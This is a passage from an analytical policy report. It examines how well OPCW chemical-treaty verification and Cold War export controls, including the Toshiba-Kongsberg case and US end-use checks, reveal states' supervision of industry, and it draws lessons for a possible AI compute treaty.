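The count also rests on self-reporting. In March 2025 the Secretariat asked every party for an update, and 136 replied. It generally left the status of the rest unchanged. The OPCW most needs to hear from the 27 states with no reported legislation, but only nine of them replied, so it knows least about this group. Some states reported less legislation than in earlier years. The OPCW attributes this partly to poor record-keeping, and several governments admitted that they had no full overview of their own laws on the subject.

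Still, the OPCW doesn't have to take all of this on trust. It had received some or all of the texts of their laws from 159 states, and lawyers in The Hague can read those laws as well as lawyers in the states that passed them. Other parties can check a state's laws more easily than any other part of its supervision, which may be why the OPCW counts them.

Even so, progress is slow. In 2013, 107 states had laws covering all seven measures. Twelve years later the number had risen by 23, but Walsh, Renaudin and colleagues (2025) pointed out that only two of those came in the latest year, in *Promoting national implementation of the Chemical Weapons Convention*, a joint statement by non-governmental organisations. Laws can also fall behind the treaty. In 2019 the parties added three families of chemicals and one single chemical to Schedule 1, with effect from June 2020. By July 2025 the change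 applied in the national law of 82 states, and 12 more were working on it. The other 99 had not acted or had not told the OPCW that they had. An AI treaty would probably have to revise its compute limits more often than the parties revise Schedule 1, since developers keep finding ways to train the same model with less compute.

### When exporter and importer disagree

Comparing trade records is more promising because it doesn't rely on a single government's declaration. If Britain declares an export to Brazil, Brazil should declare a matching import. The two figures come from different companies through different officials, and the British government cannot easily change the Brazilian figure.

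The OPCW calls a mismatch between two states' trade figures a transfer discrepancy if it exceeds a set threshold. The Stimson Center's *Transfer Discrepancies in CWC Scheduled Chemicals Trade Flows* (2022) describes the two ways this can happen. Either one state declares trade above the threshold and its partner declares none, or both declare the trade but their figures differ by more than the threshold. For a Schedule 3 chemical, the threshold is 30 tonnes.

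For trade in 2019, 581 of the 817 transfers above the thresholds did not match, which is 71 per cent. The newest figures, in the OPCW's annual report for 2024, cover trade in 2023 and are almost the same:

| | Trade in 2019 | Trade in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Declared transfers of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals between parties | 1,603 | 1,613 |
| Transfers above the thresholds | 817 | 807 |
| Transfers that did not match | 581 | 567 |
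| Share of transfers above the thresholds | 71% | 70% |
| States involved | 92 | 89 |

The Stimson Center, an American research institute, found similar rates in the years before 2019. For years, then, governments have disagreed about most of the larger chemical flows they report to a disarmament body. Most of these disagreements probably have ordinary explanations.

The OPCW's *Guidance for Completing the Transfer Discrepancies Reply Form* lists errors that cause discrepancies. Officials mistype numbers or enter litres as kilograms. "1,500 tonnes" means one and a half tonnes in some countries and fifteen hundred in others, so even a correct figure can produce a huge discrepancy. Officials also confuse one chemical with another, and customs codes may not distinguish them, because one code can cover a whole family of chemicals. Sometimes they declare the full weight of a mixture instead of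 only the weight of the scheduled chemical in it.

Timing also causes discrepancies. If a ship leaves in December and arrives in January, the exporter reports the cargo in one year and the importer in the next. Their records then differ in both years, even though both reported the shipment honestly.

Sometimes the two governments' records don't match even though both are correct. In one of the OPCW's examples, the exporting state declares 58 tonnes of a mixture under the mixture's own registry number. The importing state declares the two ingredients separately, as 22.6 and 35.4 tonnes. The totals are the same, but the Secretariat's comparison produces three discrepancies, one for each registry number.

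A state can even cause a mismatch by being stricter than the Convention requires. The Convention's rules exempt mixtures containing 30 per cent or less of many Schedule 2 chemicals, but a state may set a lower limit. In another example, an exporting state that counts mixtures above 10 per cent declares 25.8 tonnes, while an importing state that uses the 30 per cent limit declares 21 tonnes. The difference of 4.8 tonnes counts as a discrepancy, but neither state has to amend its declaration.

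Other discrepancies don't involve weapons but still show that a state has implemented the Convention incorrectly. Suppose a state's law requires a company to report its exports of a chemical only if they total a tonne or more. One company exports 1.2 tonnes and reports it, while several others export less than a tonne each, 1.4 tonnes in all, and report nothing. The state then declares 1.2 tonnes and the importing state declares 2.6. Every company obeyed the law, but the law is wrong because the Convention applies the threshold to the national total. A state could easily make the same mistake under an AI treaty if it applied a compute limit to each company and several related companies each stayed just below it.

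Some goods also pass through free ports, areas with lighter customs rules. The government responsible for the port may not know about these goods and so does not declare them. In other cases, a company never reported to its National Authority, or the state filed no declaration. These are failures of supervision because the government does not know what its own traders are doing.

### What a mismatch says about supervision

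A mismatch shows B that two countries' records differ, but not which country is responsible. B could learn more from a pattern of mismatches. If A's figures clash with those of ten trading partners, and the partners' figures mostly agree with one another, the fault is probably A's. The OPCW could look for such patterns, but the figures it publishes are totals that do not show which states' records disagree with each other.

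Mismatches are so common that a single one is weak evidence that a chemical was diverted to a weapons maker. Suppose one transfer in 1,000 hides a diversion and every diversion causes a mismatch. If 70 per cent of honest transfers also cause one, finding a mismatch raises the chance of a diversion from 1 in 1,000 to only about 1.4 in 1,000. If only 5 per cent of honest transfers did, the chance would rise to about 20 in 1,000, and an inspection might be worthwhile. Apart from the 70 per cent, these numbers are invented, and assuming that every diversion causes a mismatch overstates how strongly a mismatch points to diversion.

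The Convention has a cleaner system for its most dangerous chemicals, which are listed in Schedule 1. States must report each transfer of these chemicals in advance and declare it afterwards. The declarations for 2023 covered 29 transfers. Both the sender and the receiver had notified and declared 28 of them, and only the receiver had reported the other. Twenty-nine closely watched shipments are easier to track than 800 bulk flows, but separate notices also leave less room for error, because nobody has to add up a year's trade or guess which year a December cargo belongs to. Expensive AI chips, which makers can number individually, might suit this kind of matching better than a bulk chemical like triethanolamine does.

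B can learn something about A's supervision from how A responds to a mismatch. The Secretariat writes to both states, and each has to say what went wrong. If A's National Authority can trace the difference to a particular company's mistyped form, it evidently has records and knows how to use them. A less capable authority might just confirm its original figure. It can do this by choosing "not identified" on the reply form, an option meant for states that have checked their data and found no error. But an honest and competent state will sometimes have to choose it too, because its partner made the error.

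States are under little pressure to respond quickly. When the Secretariat queries a declaration that involves no other state, the OPCW urges the government to send at least a first response within 90 days. If the query affects whether inspectors may visit a plant and the government does not respond, the Secretariat tells the Executive Council, which is made up of member states. For transfer discrepancies, the *Declarations Handbook* sets no such period and urges states only to be prompt. The annual report says that the Secretariat is following up the 567 cases from 2023, but not how many the states have resolved. The nearly constant rate suggests that a government faces no serious consequences for leaving discrepancies unresolved.

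Some problems would never appear as mismatches. If both governments miss a shipment, their records agree. A difference of 29 tonnes in a Schedule 3 chemical doesn't count as a mismatch, and if a company misuses a chemical that never crosses a border, there are no trade records to compare. States outside the Convention don't file declarations, so a party's exports to them can't be checked this way either. In 2023, seven parties declared exports of Schedule 3 chemicals to three such states. The limit is more serious for AI, because a company can train a model entirely inside one country and no importer would have a record of it.

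Comparing trade figures would also be of little use against a government that conceals its own programme. Syria's declaration of its chemical weapons was so incomplete that Syria amended it 20 times, adding a production facility and four research facilities, among other things. The OPCW had raised 26 issues by the end of 2024, and 19 were still open. Those issues concerned a state's weapons, not a private industry, but the Secretariat found the gaps by questioning and visiting Syria over ten years, which is far more work than comparing trade figures.

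### Late and missing declarations

The filing date is easier to check than anything in the declaration itself. B can see that A's figures arrived in July when they were due in March, even if it doesn't trust the figures. Uruguay's duty to notify Argentina about the pulp mill is similarly easy to check.

Declarations for 2025 were due on 31 March 2026, and 72 states met the deadline, according to the OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026). A year earlier, 76 states filed their 2024 declarations on time and another 25 filed over the following twelve months, so about a quarter of those that filed were late. States that expect difficulties are supposed to warn the Secretariat, but only Ireland, Nigeria and Singapore had done so by the 2026 deadline.

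The length of the delay matters. Of the 25 late declarations for 2024, nine arrived within eight days of the deadline. Belgium's was one day late, and it would be unreasonable for B to conclude anything from that. Seven were more than three months late, including those of Serbia, Indonesia and Turkmenistan. Kuwait filed its declaration for 2024 on 30 March 2026, almost exactly a year late, though it then met the deadline for 2025. A government that needs an extra year to report what its chemical companies did probably wasn't following them closely at the time.

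These dates don't track the OPCW's count of laws very well. Kenya is among the 27 states with no reported legislation, but it filed on time in both years. Indonesia has law covering all seven initial measures, yet it filed four months late for 2024 and missed the deadline again for 2025. Two countries are weak evidence, and Kenya may have less to report. But if B had only the count of laws, it would wrongly rank Indonesia above Kenya on filing on time, the one duty that B can check from dates alone.

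Late filing also makes the trade comparison less reliable. Until a state declares its imports, its partners' exports to it can't be matched, and the OPCW lists missing declarations among the causes of discrepancies. States that filed for 2023 named 124 parties as taking part in trade in Schedule 3 chemicals, but only 102 parties had filed. At least 22 states therefore appear in the records only because another state named them. Some of them will have imported less than 30 tonnes of each chemical, which they didn't have to declare. Others may have broken the rules. The published figures don't show which states did, so the scale of the problem is hard to judge.

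By the end of March 2026, 92 parties had sent nothing for 2024. Many of them presumably had nothing to declare, but only 11 states had explicitly reported this by filing what the OPCW calls a nil declaration. An AI treaty could easily remove the doubt by requiring every party to file a declaration every year, even if only to confirm that no company in the country had trained a model above the limit.

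## Chemical plant inspections and their limits

An inspection lets outsiders compare a company's declaration with the plant, so it gives B some evidence compiled by someone other than A. In 2024 OPCW inspectors made 200 visits to chemical industry sites, including 137 to the Convention's "other chemical production facilities", or general plants for short.

### From the phone call to the final report

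Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Regime for Other Chemical Production Facilities*, the OPCW uses a computer to pick general chemical plants at random for inspection. It weights the draw to spread inspections fairly across the world and to reflect what it knows about each site. It must give the government at least 120 hours' notice before the team reaches the plant, compared with at least 48 hours for a Schedule 2 site.

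If the plant is in Britain, the country's National Authority, known as UKNA, phones the company as soon as the notice arrives. According to *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention*, UKNA's guide for firms, two to four inspectors then land at one of six airports, where British officials check their passports, equipment and written mandate. Usually two civil servants and a technical adviser from the defence laboratory at Porton Down escort them throughout the visit.

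A manager at the plant has up to three hours to explain the site. Until then, the inspectors know little about its processes, because companies don't have to declare them. The inspectors may take a tour, and they agree on a plan for the areas they want to see, which typically include control rooms, disused plants, warehouses and waste treatment. They also ask about first-aid rooms and the medicines kept there, presumably because a stock of nerve-agent antidotes would need explaining. At a general plant, they particularly aim to confirm that nobody is making Schedule 1 chemicals.

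The company can protect its trade secrets through managed access, which means limiting what the inspectors see without turning them away. Staff may cover equipment, log off computers, clear papers from an office, or let the inspectors choose one building or filing cabinet and show them only that. The company still has to show that it complies with the Convention. UKNA advises firms to use these measures sparingly, because a plant that routinely hides things will look suspicious.

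The inspectors then check the records. For scheduled chemicals they calculate a mass balance, which compares what came into the site with what went out. Suppose a company began the year with empty tanks, made 300 tonnes of a chemical, sold 240 and used 50. The inspectors can look for the ten tonnes that should be left. At a general plant they check only the previous year's total production, and the Convention gives them access to records only if they and the government agree that it would help.

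Inspectors can also test for scheduled chemicals, but they did so in only six of the 200 inspections in 2024. Plant staff take the samples while the inspectors watch. An inspection of a general plant can last no more than 24 hours unless both sides agree to extend it. The team has another 24 hours to draft its findings, which the company and UKNA may ask it to correct. Before the inspectors leave, UKNA makes sure that they have erased their hard drives and are taking no documents without the company's consent. A final report usually follows within two weeks.

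### Whose mistake the inspectors have found

OPCW inspectors grade the problems they find in three ways:

| Grade | Typical problem | Inspections in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Gather further information | A wrong address, owner, number of plants or production range | 108 |
| Issue requiring further attention | A plant or chemical that nobody declared, or a badly wrong quantity | 11 |
| Uncertainty | Missing records or refused access, so the team cannot rule out diversion or Schedule 1 production | 0 |

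A wrong address is a clerical error, and B shouldn't read much into it. An undeclared unit on a declared site is more serious. Whether the company hid the unit or misread the form, A's regulator sent The Hague an incomplete declaration. Any regulator could miss one unit, but if inspectors kept finding undeclared units at different companies in A, B could reasonably conclude that A's officials were forwarding forms without checking them.

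The OPCW's annual report doesn't name the governments responsible for the 11 serious cases. Some governments had also mistakenly declared too much, which led inspectors to visit three general plants that weren't subject to inspection.

The notice period limits what B can learn about A's normal supervision. UKNA visits newly declared Schedule 2 sites, and Schedule 3 sites above the inspection threshold, to explain what the law requires. It may first visit a general plant only after the OPCW has announced an inspection. Helping a company prepare is proper, but the inspectors then see the plant after its regulator has had five days to put the paperwork in order.

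The absence of uncertainties is encouraging, but B should interpret it cautiously. An uncertainty suggests to every other party that the inspected state is breaking the Convention, so inspectors may prefer to negotiate until they have seen just enough to avoid recording one.

### What the British regulator discloses

Britain's Chemical Weapons Act requires the government to report to Parliament every year on the Act's operation. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026) shows what a fairly open regulator publishes. The UK National Authority (UKNA), part of the department, deals with about 350 organisations a year. It filed the declaration for 2024 on 18 March 2025, about two weeks early. Eleven organisations received licences to handle Schedule 1 chemicals.

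Britain received five OPCW inspections in 2025, and none left unresolved issues. Two took place at the government's laboratory at Porton Down, so the inspectors saw only three industrial sites. The OPCW knows how many inspectors it sent and when Britain filed, so B could confirm this part of the account without trusting Britain.

The department published much less about its own enforcement. Its report has no count of the plants that British officials visited, the forms they sent back, or the companies they warned or prosecuted. A company commits an offence if it fails to keep adequate records or denies inspectors sufficient access, but B can't tell whether the government has ever charged a company with either offence. There may have been nothing to report in 2025, but the department could have published zeros to show that.

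The report also shows that the number of organisations declaring general chemical production fell from 153 in 1998 to 66 in 2025. British industry may make fewer of these chemicals, or some companies may have stopped declaring without anyone noticing. The department offers no explanation, and OPCW inspectors wouldn't discover any such companies on routine visits, because they choose only from the sites that Britain declares.

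### What 200 inspections can find

The OPCW carried out 241 industry inspections each year from 2015 to 2019. The number fell to 80 in 2021, during the pandemic, and had recovered to 200 by 2024. At its 2025 conference, the OPCW approved 210 inspections for 2026 and 241 for 2027, although the money for 2027 was provisional (OPCW, 2025). India's *Agenda Item 13* (2025), a statement to the conference, stressed the importance of keeping to 241.

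Two hundred inspections a year cover about 4 per cent of the 5,072 facilities open to inspection. In 2024, inspectors reached 39 per cent of Schedule 1 facilities and 18 per cent of Schedule 2 sites, but only 3 per cent of general plants. At that rate, inspectors would visit a given general plant about once every 32 years.

Even so, a small sample can reveal a common problem. Suppose a share d of all sites is deficient, for instance because each has an undeclared unit. One randomly chosen site is sound with probability 1 − d. If the inspectors visit n sites, the chance that all of them are sound is about (1 − d)^n, so the chance of finding at least one deficient site is about 1 − (1 − d)^n. The formula is approximate because it ignores the fact that inspectors rarely visit the same site twice in a year. For the OPCW's numbers it gives:

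| Deficient sites | Chance of finding at least one in 200 inspections | Chance in 241 inspections |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (about 254 sites) | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% (about 51 sites) | 87% | 91% |
| 0.1% (about 5 sites) | 18% | 21% |
| A single site | 4% | 5% |

Random inspections are therefore much better at detecting careless supervision, which leaves faults at many sites, than at finding one secret weapons plant. The 41 extra inspections that India wants would make little difference to either. The inspectors' skill matters more. If they recognised a deficiency only half the time, the 87 per cent in the table would fall to 63.

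The figures are also for the whole world, whereas B wants to know about A. The Convention caps the inspections of Schedule 3 sites and general plants that a state can receive in a year at three plus 5 per cent of the sites it has declared, or at 20 if that is lower. If A has 100 such sites, it can receive at most eight inspections. If five of the sites are deficient, the chance of finding at least one of them that year is only about a third. The chance would rise to about 87 per cent over five years if A received the maximum every year and never fixed the problem. The cap reduces coverage most in countries with large industries, because a state with 1,000 sites can have at most 2 per cent inspected in a year.

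Frontier AI involves so few companies that inspectors could plausibly visit every large declared data centre each year instead of sampling them. But the formula holds only if inspectors recognise any violation at the sites they visit. If a visit to an offending data centre exposes the violation only 30 per cent of the time, visiting every data centre in the country once still leaves a 70 per cent chance of missing it. Repeat visits may not help much, since a disguise that fooled the inspectors once could fool them again.

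Violations are probably harder to recognise in a data centre than in a chemical plant. Pipes, residues and tonnes of stock are difficult to clear away in five days, but a company can switch from one computing job to another in minutes with no visible change. Managed access is also harder. A chemical company can often cover its secret equipment and still let inspectors test for nerve agents, but an AI company's most valuable secrets include its models and training code, which may be what the inspectors need to examine. Even inspecting every declared data centre would not reveal undeclared ones.

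### How American law narrows inspections

A treaty can give inspectors the right to enter a plant, but they usually exercise it under the law of the country they are visiting. That law can matter a great deal, even in a state that helped create the treaty, such as the United States.

The first problem was delay. The Convention came into force in April 1997 and gave its original parties 30 days to list their general plants. The Arms Control Association reported that the US declaration of May 1997 left out commercial facilities because Congress had not passed a law extending the obligations to companies. Congress passed one in October 1998, but the Association described further "bureaucratic wrangling" between government agencies before the rules for industry were ready. In May 2000 the Commerce Department's export bureau announced that the United States had submitted information on its industrial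 sites and that inspections would start that month (BIS, *U.S. Submits Information for Chemical Weapons Convention; Inspections Begin this Month*, 2000).

For three years, other parties had no official declaration of what American companies were doing, because the US government had not organised itself to ask them. The companies do not seem to have caused the delay. According to *Stay the Course on Chemical Weapons Ban*, in Issues in Science and Technology, the US chemical industry had supported the Convention and accepted the burden of reporting and inspections, but lacked the guidelines it needed to comply.

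The 1998 act, now part of *Title 22* of the U.S. Code, also restricts the inspections themselves. A plant's owner may refuse consent "for any reason or no reason", and the government must then get a warrant from a judge. For a routine inspection this is mostly a formality, since the judge must issue it promptly if the government shows that the site is subject to inspection and that the OPCW selected it properly. Wilfully obstructing an authorised inspection is illegal.

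The restriction on samples is more troublesome. The American act bars inspectors from sending any sample they collect in the United States to a laboratory abroad. The Convention already lets a government refuse off-site analysis at general plants, but the act's ban is set in advance and covers every kind of inspection. If B suspected the US government of protecting a company, it would have to accept an analysis done in the United States. Other states could copy the rule, and the United States would then struggle to object.

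The act's strongest limit on inspections allows the President to deny a request to inspect "any facility" if he determines that the inspection may threaten national security. The Congressional Research Service's *Chemical Weapons Convention* records that supporters of the treaty lobbied against this power and the ban on exporting samples, which they regarded as "treaty-breaking". Defenders argued that these provisions protect national security and companies' confidential information.

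That defence is weak, because the Convention already protects both through managed access. The British government tested managed access by staging trial inspections at its own sensitive sites. John Walker, a Foreign Office official, concluded that even the most sensitive building can allow some form of access, provided the hosts prepare carefully (Tucker (2002), in *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*). A similar exemption in an AI treaty would do more damage. Governments increasingly treat their leading AI companies as national security assets, so the exemption would cover the companies that B most wants inspected.

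### Challenge inspections

Routine inspections cover only declared sites, but the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* gives every party the right to demand a challenge inspection of any place in another party's territory, including a private company's premises. The inspected state "shall permit" the inspection. The Executive Council can stop it only if three-quarters of all its members vote to do so within 12 hours, and neither the requesting state nor the inspected state may vote. Every party then receives the report, which must assess how much access and co-operation the inspectors got, so a government could still obstruct them but would find that hard to conceal.

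Challenge inspections can take days to begin. The inspected state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team lands. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* then allows time to negotiate the site's boundary, and the team may wait up to 108 hours after landing to enter an undeclared site. With the minimum notice, the total can reach 120 hours, the same as the minimum notice for a routine visit to a general plant.

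During part of the wait, inspectors can watch the exits and search departing lorries, but they may not search people or their private cars. This compromise is reasonable when the evidence is a tank of chemicals, but it would work poorly for AI because an employee could carry the important files out in a pocket.

American law adds another obstacle. Under BIS's *CWC Clarification Procedures (Consultations and Challenge Inspections)*, a US company has four hours to decide whether to consent to a challenge inspection. If it refuses, the government needs a criminal search warrant, which requires probable cause to believe that someone is breaking the law. The Convention directs inspected states to take account of their constitutional limits on searches, so the warrant requirement is defensible. But a challenge inspection is meant to settle a suspicion, and B might have good grounds for suspicion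 without enough evidence to satisfy an American judge, or have intelligence that it would never show to an American court.

No state has ever requested a challenge inspection, according to UKNA. By 2002 the United States had repeatedly accused Iran of violating the Convention, and Cuba had accused the United States over its base at Guantánamo Bay, but neither accuser had asked for an inspection. The threat of inspection may deter governments from cheating, because they know that inspectors could turn up anywhere, but deterrence probably doesn't fully explain the lack of requests when serious suspicions remained unresolved.

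Tucker, who edited the proceedings of a workshop on the subject, listed reasons why governments hesitate to request an inspection. A request is a political act, it may expose intelligence sources, and the accused state may retaliate by demanding an inspection of the accuser. He also thought inspectors were unlikely to find anything as conclusive as filled munitions, although they might find a pattern of anomalies. The accuser therefore takes a considerable risk for a result that may be ambiguous. It may also have to pay some of the costs if the Executive Council decides that it abused the procedure.

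Syria is the hardest case for the view that the threat of a challenge inspection works, because that threat did not persuade the Syrian government to declare its chemical weapons programme fully. Greengarden (2020) argued for a challenge inspection in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, after the April 2018 attack on Douma killed about 43 people. States may have thought it unnecessary because the OPCW already had other teams investigating Syria.

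The evidence suggests that the inspection procedure has more likely fallen into disuse than deterred violations. Nobody can count the violations that the threat of inspection prevented, and a cautious government might still worry about being the first target. But Tucker reported in 2002 that some officials and analysts feared the procedure would lose its deterrent value unless somebody used it soon, and Masterson was still urging states to set a precedent by using it in 2021. A government that has watched other parties voice suspicions for years without acting on them has less reason to fear an inspection.

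An AI treaty could give each party a few visits a year that everyone expects it to use, so that requesting one would no longer amount to an accusation. But rivals would probably use their visits to inspect each other's best laboratories, and governments would accept that only if they trusted managed access to protect their companies' secrets.

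## Export controls: the Toshiba case and today's AI chips

During the Cold War, Western governments tried to keep militarily useful goods out of the Soviet bloc. They agreed on lists of restricted goods in the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), a small body in Paris, and each government then licensed its own exporters. The governments had no equivalent of OPCW inspectors, who can walk through declared plants.

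CoCom rested on a gentlemen's agreement and could not punish a member that ignored its export control lists. *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (Wrubel, 1989) reports that each government decided for itself whether to bring a sale to the committee. The United States overlooked its allies' evasions for years because it feared that pressure would break up the committee. Parties to an AI treaty could also be tempted not to look too hard for breaches, in order to preserve an agreement they value.

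In 1987 it emerged that companies in Japan and Norway, both CoCom members, had sold the Soviet Union machine tools that CoCom banned. Both states had export laws, criminal penalties and a licensing office. If B had checked only for these, it would have found all three and missed the banned sales.

### What the ministries approved

In April 1981 Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese electronics group Toshiba, agreed to sell four large machines for milling ships' propellers to a Soviet trade agency for about $17 million. Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk, a state-owned Norwegian arms maker, supplied the computerised controllers. The machines could cut along nine axes at once, but CoCom allowed no more than two on machines sold to the Soviet bloc. They went to a shipyard in Leningrad, and American officials believed they helped the Soviet navy make quieter submarines.

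Toshiba Machine told Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) that the machines had two axes. In August 1981 the ministry certified that they needed no export approval, so it never licensed the sale. In *The State of Japan v. Toshiba Machine Co., and others* (1988), the Tokyo District Court found that the company had exploited officials who "assume that truth is written in all the application forms". Wrubel notes that the model named on the application did not appear in the company's sales brochures. An official who checked the brochures might have become suspicious.

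The system was designed to rely on trust. The Nomos Corporation, a Washington firm that studied Japan's controls about three years after the scandal, described officials as trusting companies to be truthful in their applications, and companies as trusting officials to decide quickly and fairly. Norway's system worked in much the same way. In *Stille propell i storpolitisk storm*, a study for the Norwegian Institute for Defence Studies, Wicken (1988) explained that customs officers were not equipped to examine exports physically and relied on the companies' own controls and paperwork. Wicken thought the Kongsberg order had probably looked like routine business.

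Japan's law had a serious defect, but the ministry could probably still have stopped the machines in 1981 if its officials had checked what they were. In 1969 a Tokyo court had ruled that the ministry could restrict exports only for economic reasons, which left its enforcement of CoCom's lists without a legal basis. The ministry kept enforcing the lists anyway, and exporters rarely objected. A lawyer working for B would have spotted the defect and might have reported that Japan could not enforce the lists, when in practice it did.

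### One letter and three denials

The first warning came in December 1985, when a man named Kumagai wrote to CoCom about the sale. He had worked in Moscow for Wako Koeki, a small trading firm that helped arrange it, and had since lost his job. His report was true, though Japanese officials said he had first demanded money for his silence.

MITI received the information through the Foreign Ministry and interviewed the people involved ten times. In March 1986 it reported that it had found "no clear grounds for suspecting illegal exports". These details come from *Japan Export Control Violation Cases* (Hamamoto, 2026), which was written by a seller of compliance software and relies largely on Japanese parliamentary records. While MITI investigated, the companies were deceiving it. The court found that those involved had agreed to destroy documents and file a false report.

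American officials then raised the matter repeatedly. A CIA officer who worked on the case set out the chronology in *The Toshiba Case* (1990), an article in the agency's journal. The table adds details from the Office of Management and Budget's *Department of State Position Papers on Mandatory Trade Sanctions* (1987).

| Period | What outsiders did | What the Japanese government did |
|---|---|---|
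| Early to mid-1986 | US diplomats presented intelligence about the machines | Denied the allegations |
| December 1986 | A US under secretary of defence returned with fuller intelligence | Rejected the complaint, using information supplied by Toshiba |
| January to March 1987 | US officials presented evidence at a CoCom meeting in Paris | Denied involvement again |
| March to April 1987 | American newspapers reported the story, and Congress took an interest | Reopened the inquiry; police searched 14 offices and homes |
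| May to July 1987 | Both houses of Congress voted for sanctions | Admitted the violation, punished the companies and began to change the law |

The Japanese government was certainly deceived at first, but it may also have been unwilling to act. When an insider told it what to look for, it asked the suspects and accepted their answer. In December 1986 it answered an ally's intelligence with information from the accused group. A Japanese police official later told The Christian Science Monitor that whenever the police had asked MITI about a suspicious sale, "they always said the thing was not against Cocom". Wrubel relays Japanese press allegations that ministry staff had advised Toshiba Machine on ways around the rules, though the court treated the officials as victims of the deception. B could not have told in 1986 which explanation was right, and even the later record is consistent with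 both.

MITI reopened the inquiry and held more interviews, but Toshiba Machine again sent it false statements, stamped with the president's seal, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *US ire grows as details of Toshiba Machine affair unfold*. The company admitted the truth only around the end of April 1987, when MITI filed a criminal complaint and the police seized documents and employees' diaries.

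Japanese officials credited Kumagai's letter with revealing the sale, while Pentagon officials said they had pieced the story together from other clues. King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) allows that both accounts may be right. Neither group of officials credited the licensing offices in Tokyo or Oslo.

Norway moved faster than Japan once the Americans had presented their evidence in Paris. Its prosecutor general ordered a police investigation on 27 February 1987, while Japan was still denying everything. But the police finished on 3 June having charged only one of eight suspects, and the two-year time limit for export offences expired the next day. According to King's College London, Kongsberg's links to the state also made investigators reluctant to investigate further. B should therefore be careful about treating a quick admission as a sign of thorough supervision,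 particularly if the investigating government owns the company.

### What moved the Japanese government

The United States, Japan's closest ally, warned Japan privately for about a year and achieved almost nothing. Six weeks after the first newspaper story, police seized two roomfuls of evidence. The American evidence had improved during that year, so Japan's first denial may have been more reasonable than its third. But the Japanese government already had the fuller intelligence in December 1986 and rejected it, which suggests that publicity probably did more than the evidence to restart the investigation.

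Trade pressure then helped produce reforms. In the summer of 1987 the Senate voted 92 to 5 to ban most Toshiba products, which could have cost the group up to $4 billion a year in sales. Japan had a new export law by 4 September. The law let the ministry restrict exports for international security reasons, which fixed the defect of 1969, and raised the maximum prison sentence from three years to five. According to the Nomos Corporation, the ministry increased its export-control staff from 40 to 103 within about a year, during a freeze on most public hiring. Nearly 2,200 companies set up internal compliance programmes, and the ministry had approved about 700 of them by the time of the study.

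Congress passed the American sanctions in August 1988. An executive order that December, held by the National Archives, barred federal agencies for three years from buying from Toshiba, Kongsberg and the subsidiaries involved. The Reagan administration had opposed mandatory sanctions, arguing that they would make allies less willing to co-operate. Its argument had some merit, because Japan was punished after it had already done much of what Washington wanted. But the threat of sanctions had achieved more than the administration's quiet diplomacy. An AI treaty could try to preserve the incentive to comply by suspending penalties once a state investigates properly and repairs its supervision.

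The criminal trial ended in March 1988 with a fine of 2 million yen for Toshiba Machine and suspended prison sentences for two employees. They were convicted only over parts and software sent in 1984. The Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case* reported that the three-year time limit for charges over the machines themselves had already passed. The fine was about 0.05 per cent of the value of the four machines.

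MITI's failed inquiry may have caused part of that leniency. The four machines left Japan between December 1982 and June 1983, so prosecutors still had time to bring charges over the last shipments when the ministry gave up in March 1986, but not a year later. The ministry's penalty, a one-year ban on trade with the Soviet bloc, hurt the company far more than the court's sentence did. King's College London estimates that the ban cost the company over $100 million. B would have underestimated Japan's response if it had looked only at criminal sentences.

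The reforms changed Japan's response to warnings more clearly than its ability to find violations. By March 1988 the police official was describing MITI as "very cooperative". The ministry also had a permanent team investigating illegal exports, but a tip from the US government led it to two trading firms, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Special Japanese team probes illegal technology transfers*. One of them, Shinsei Koeki, received a 200,000 yen fine and a one-month export ban, according to the National Academies' *Punishment of Foreign Exchange Law COCOM-related Export Violations* (1990). Japan had made progress in that it had begun to act on outside information instead of explaining it away, but B would still have wanted to see a case that the ministry had found by itself.

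### End-use checks depend on the host

CoCom closed in 1994, and no body with inspectors replaced it. The United States instead sends its own officials to some of the foreign companies that buy sensitive American goods. They can visit before a sale to judge whether the buyer is genuine, and after delivery to see whether the goods are where the buyer promised. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General (2026) calls both kinds of visit end-use checks. These checks matter for treaty verification because they give one state direct evidence about companies in another.

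The Commerce Department's export bureau, BIS, made over 1,400 of these checks in 60 countries in the 2024 fiscal year, according to a bill in the U.S. Congress. But in 2025 it had only 11 export control officers stationed abroad. In June 2026 the department's Office of Inspector General reported that officers verify less than 1 per cent of the items exported each year to China and Hong Kong.

A small sample can reveal a common problem, as it can with chemical plants, but only if officials choose it at random. They usually visit buyers who look risky. In the State Department's parallel programme for arms exports, fewer than a third of the cases closed in the 2025 fiscal year were unfavourable, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Officials had chosen many of those cases for their warning signs, so the figure can't be used to estimate what share of all American arms exports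 go astray.

The visiting state's supervision can be weak too. Where BIS has no officer, it may rely on Commerce staff whose main job is to promote American exports. In a review of firearms exports, the GAO, which audits the government for Congress, found that BIS had no reasonable assurance that these staff were qualified and impartial. MITI had a similar conflict of interest in the 1980s. Money may be less of an obstacle than it was. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025) requests $239 million for the bureau's defence-related work, about twice what it received in 2024.

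Hiring more officers does not give the bureau the right to enter a company abroad without the host government's permission. In China, the Ministry of Commerce has to arrange the visit. Governments used to be able to delay visits for years while their companies kept buying American goods.

Under a policy BIS adopted in October 2022, the bureau starts to place a company on its Unverified List if the host government prevents a check for 60 days. Listing makes American suppliers take extra precautions. After another 60 days without a check, the bureau starts to move the company to the Entity List, and suppliers then need a licence that they often cannot get. In December 2022 the bureau removed 25 Chinese companies from the Unverified List because Chinese officials had let the checks go ahead, and moved nine Russian companies to the Entity List because their government still refused.

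The policy punishes a company for something its government did, which is unfair to an honest buyer. But it gives that buyer a reason to lobby its government for access, and in China this seems to have worked. Russia was already under heavy sanctions and had less to lose. Parties to an AI treaty could apply the same pressure only to a state whose companies still want something from them, such as chips or customers.

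### What governments did about diverted AI chips

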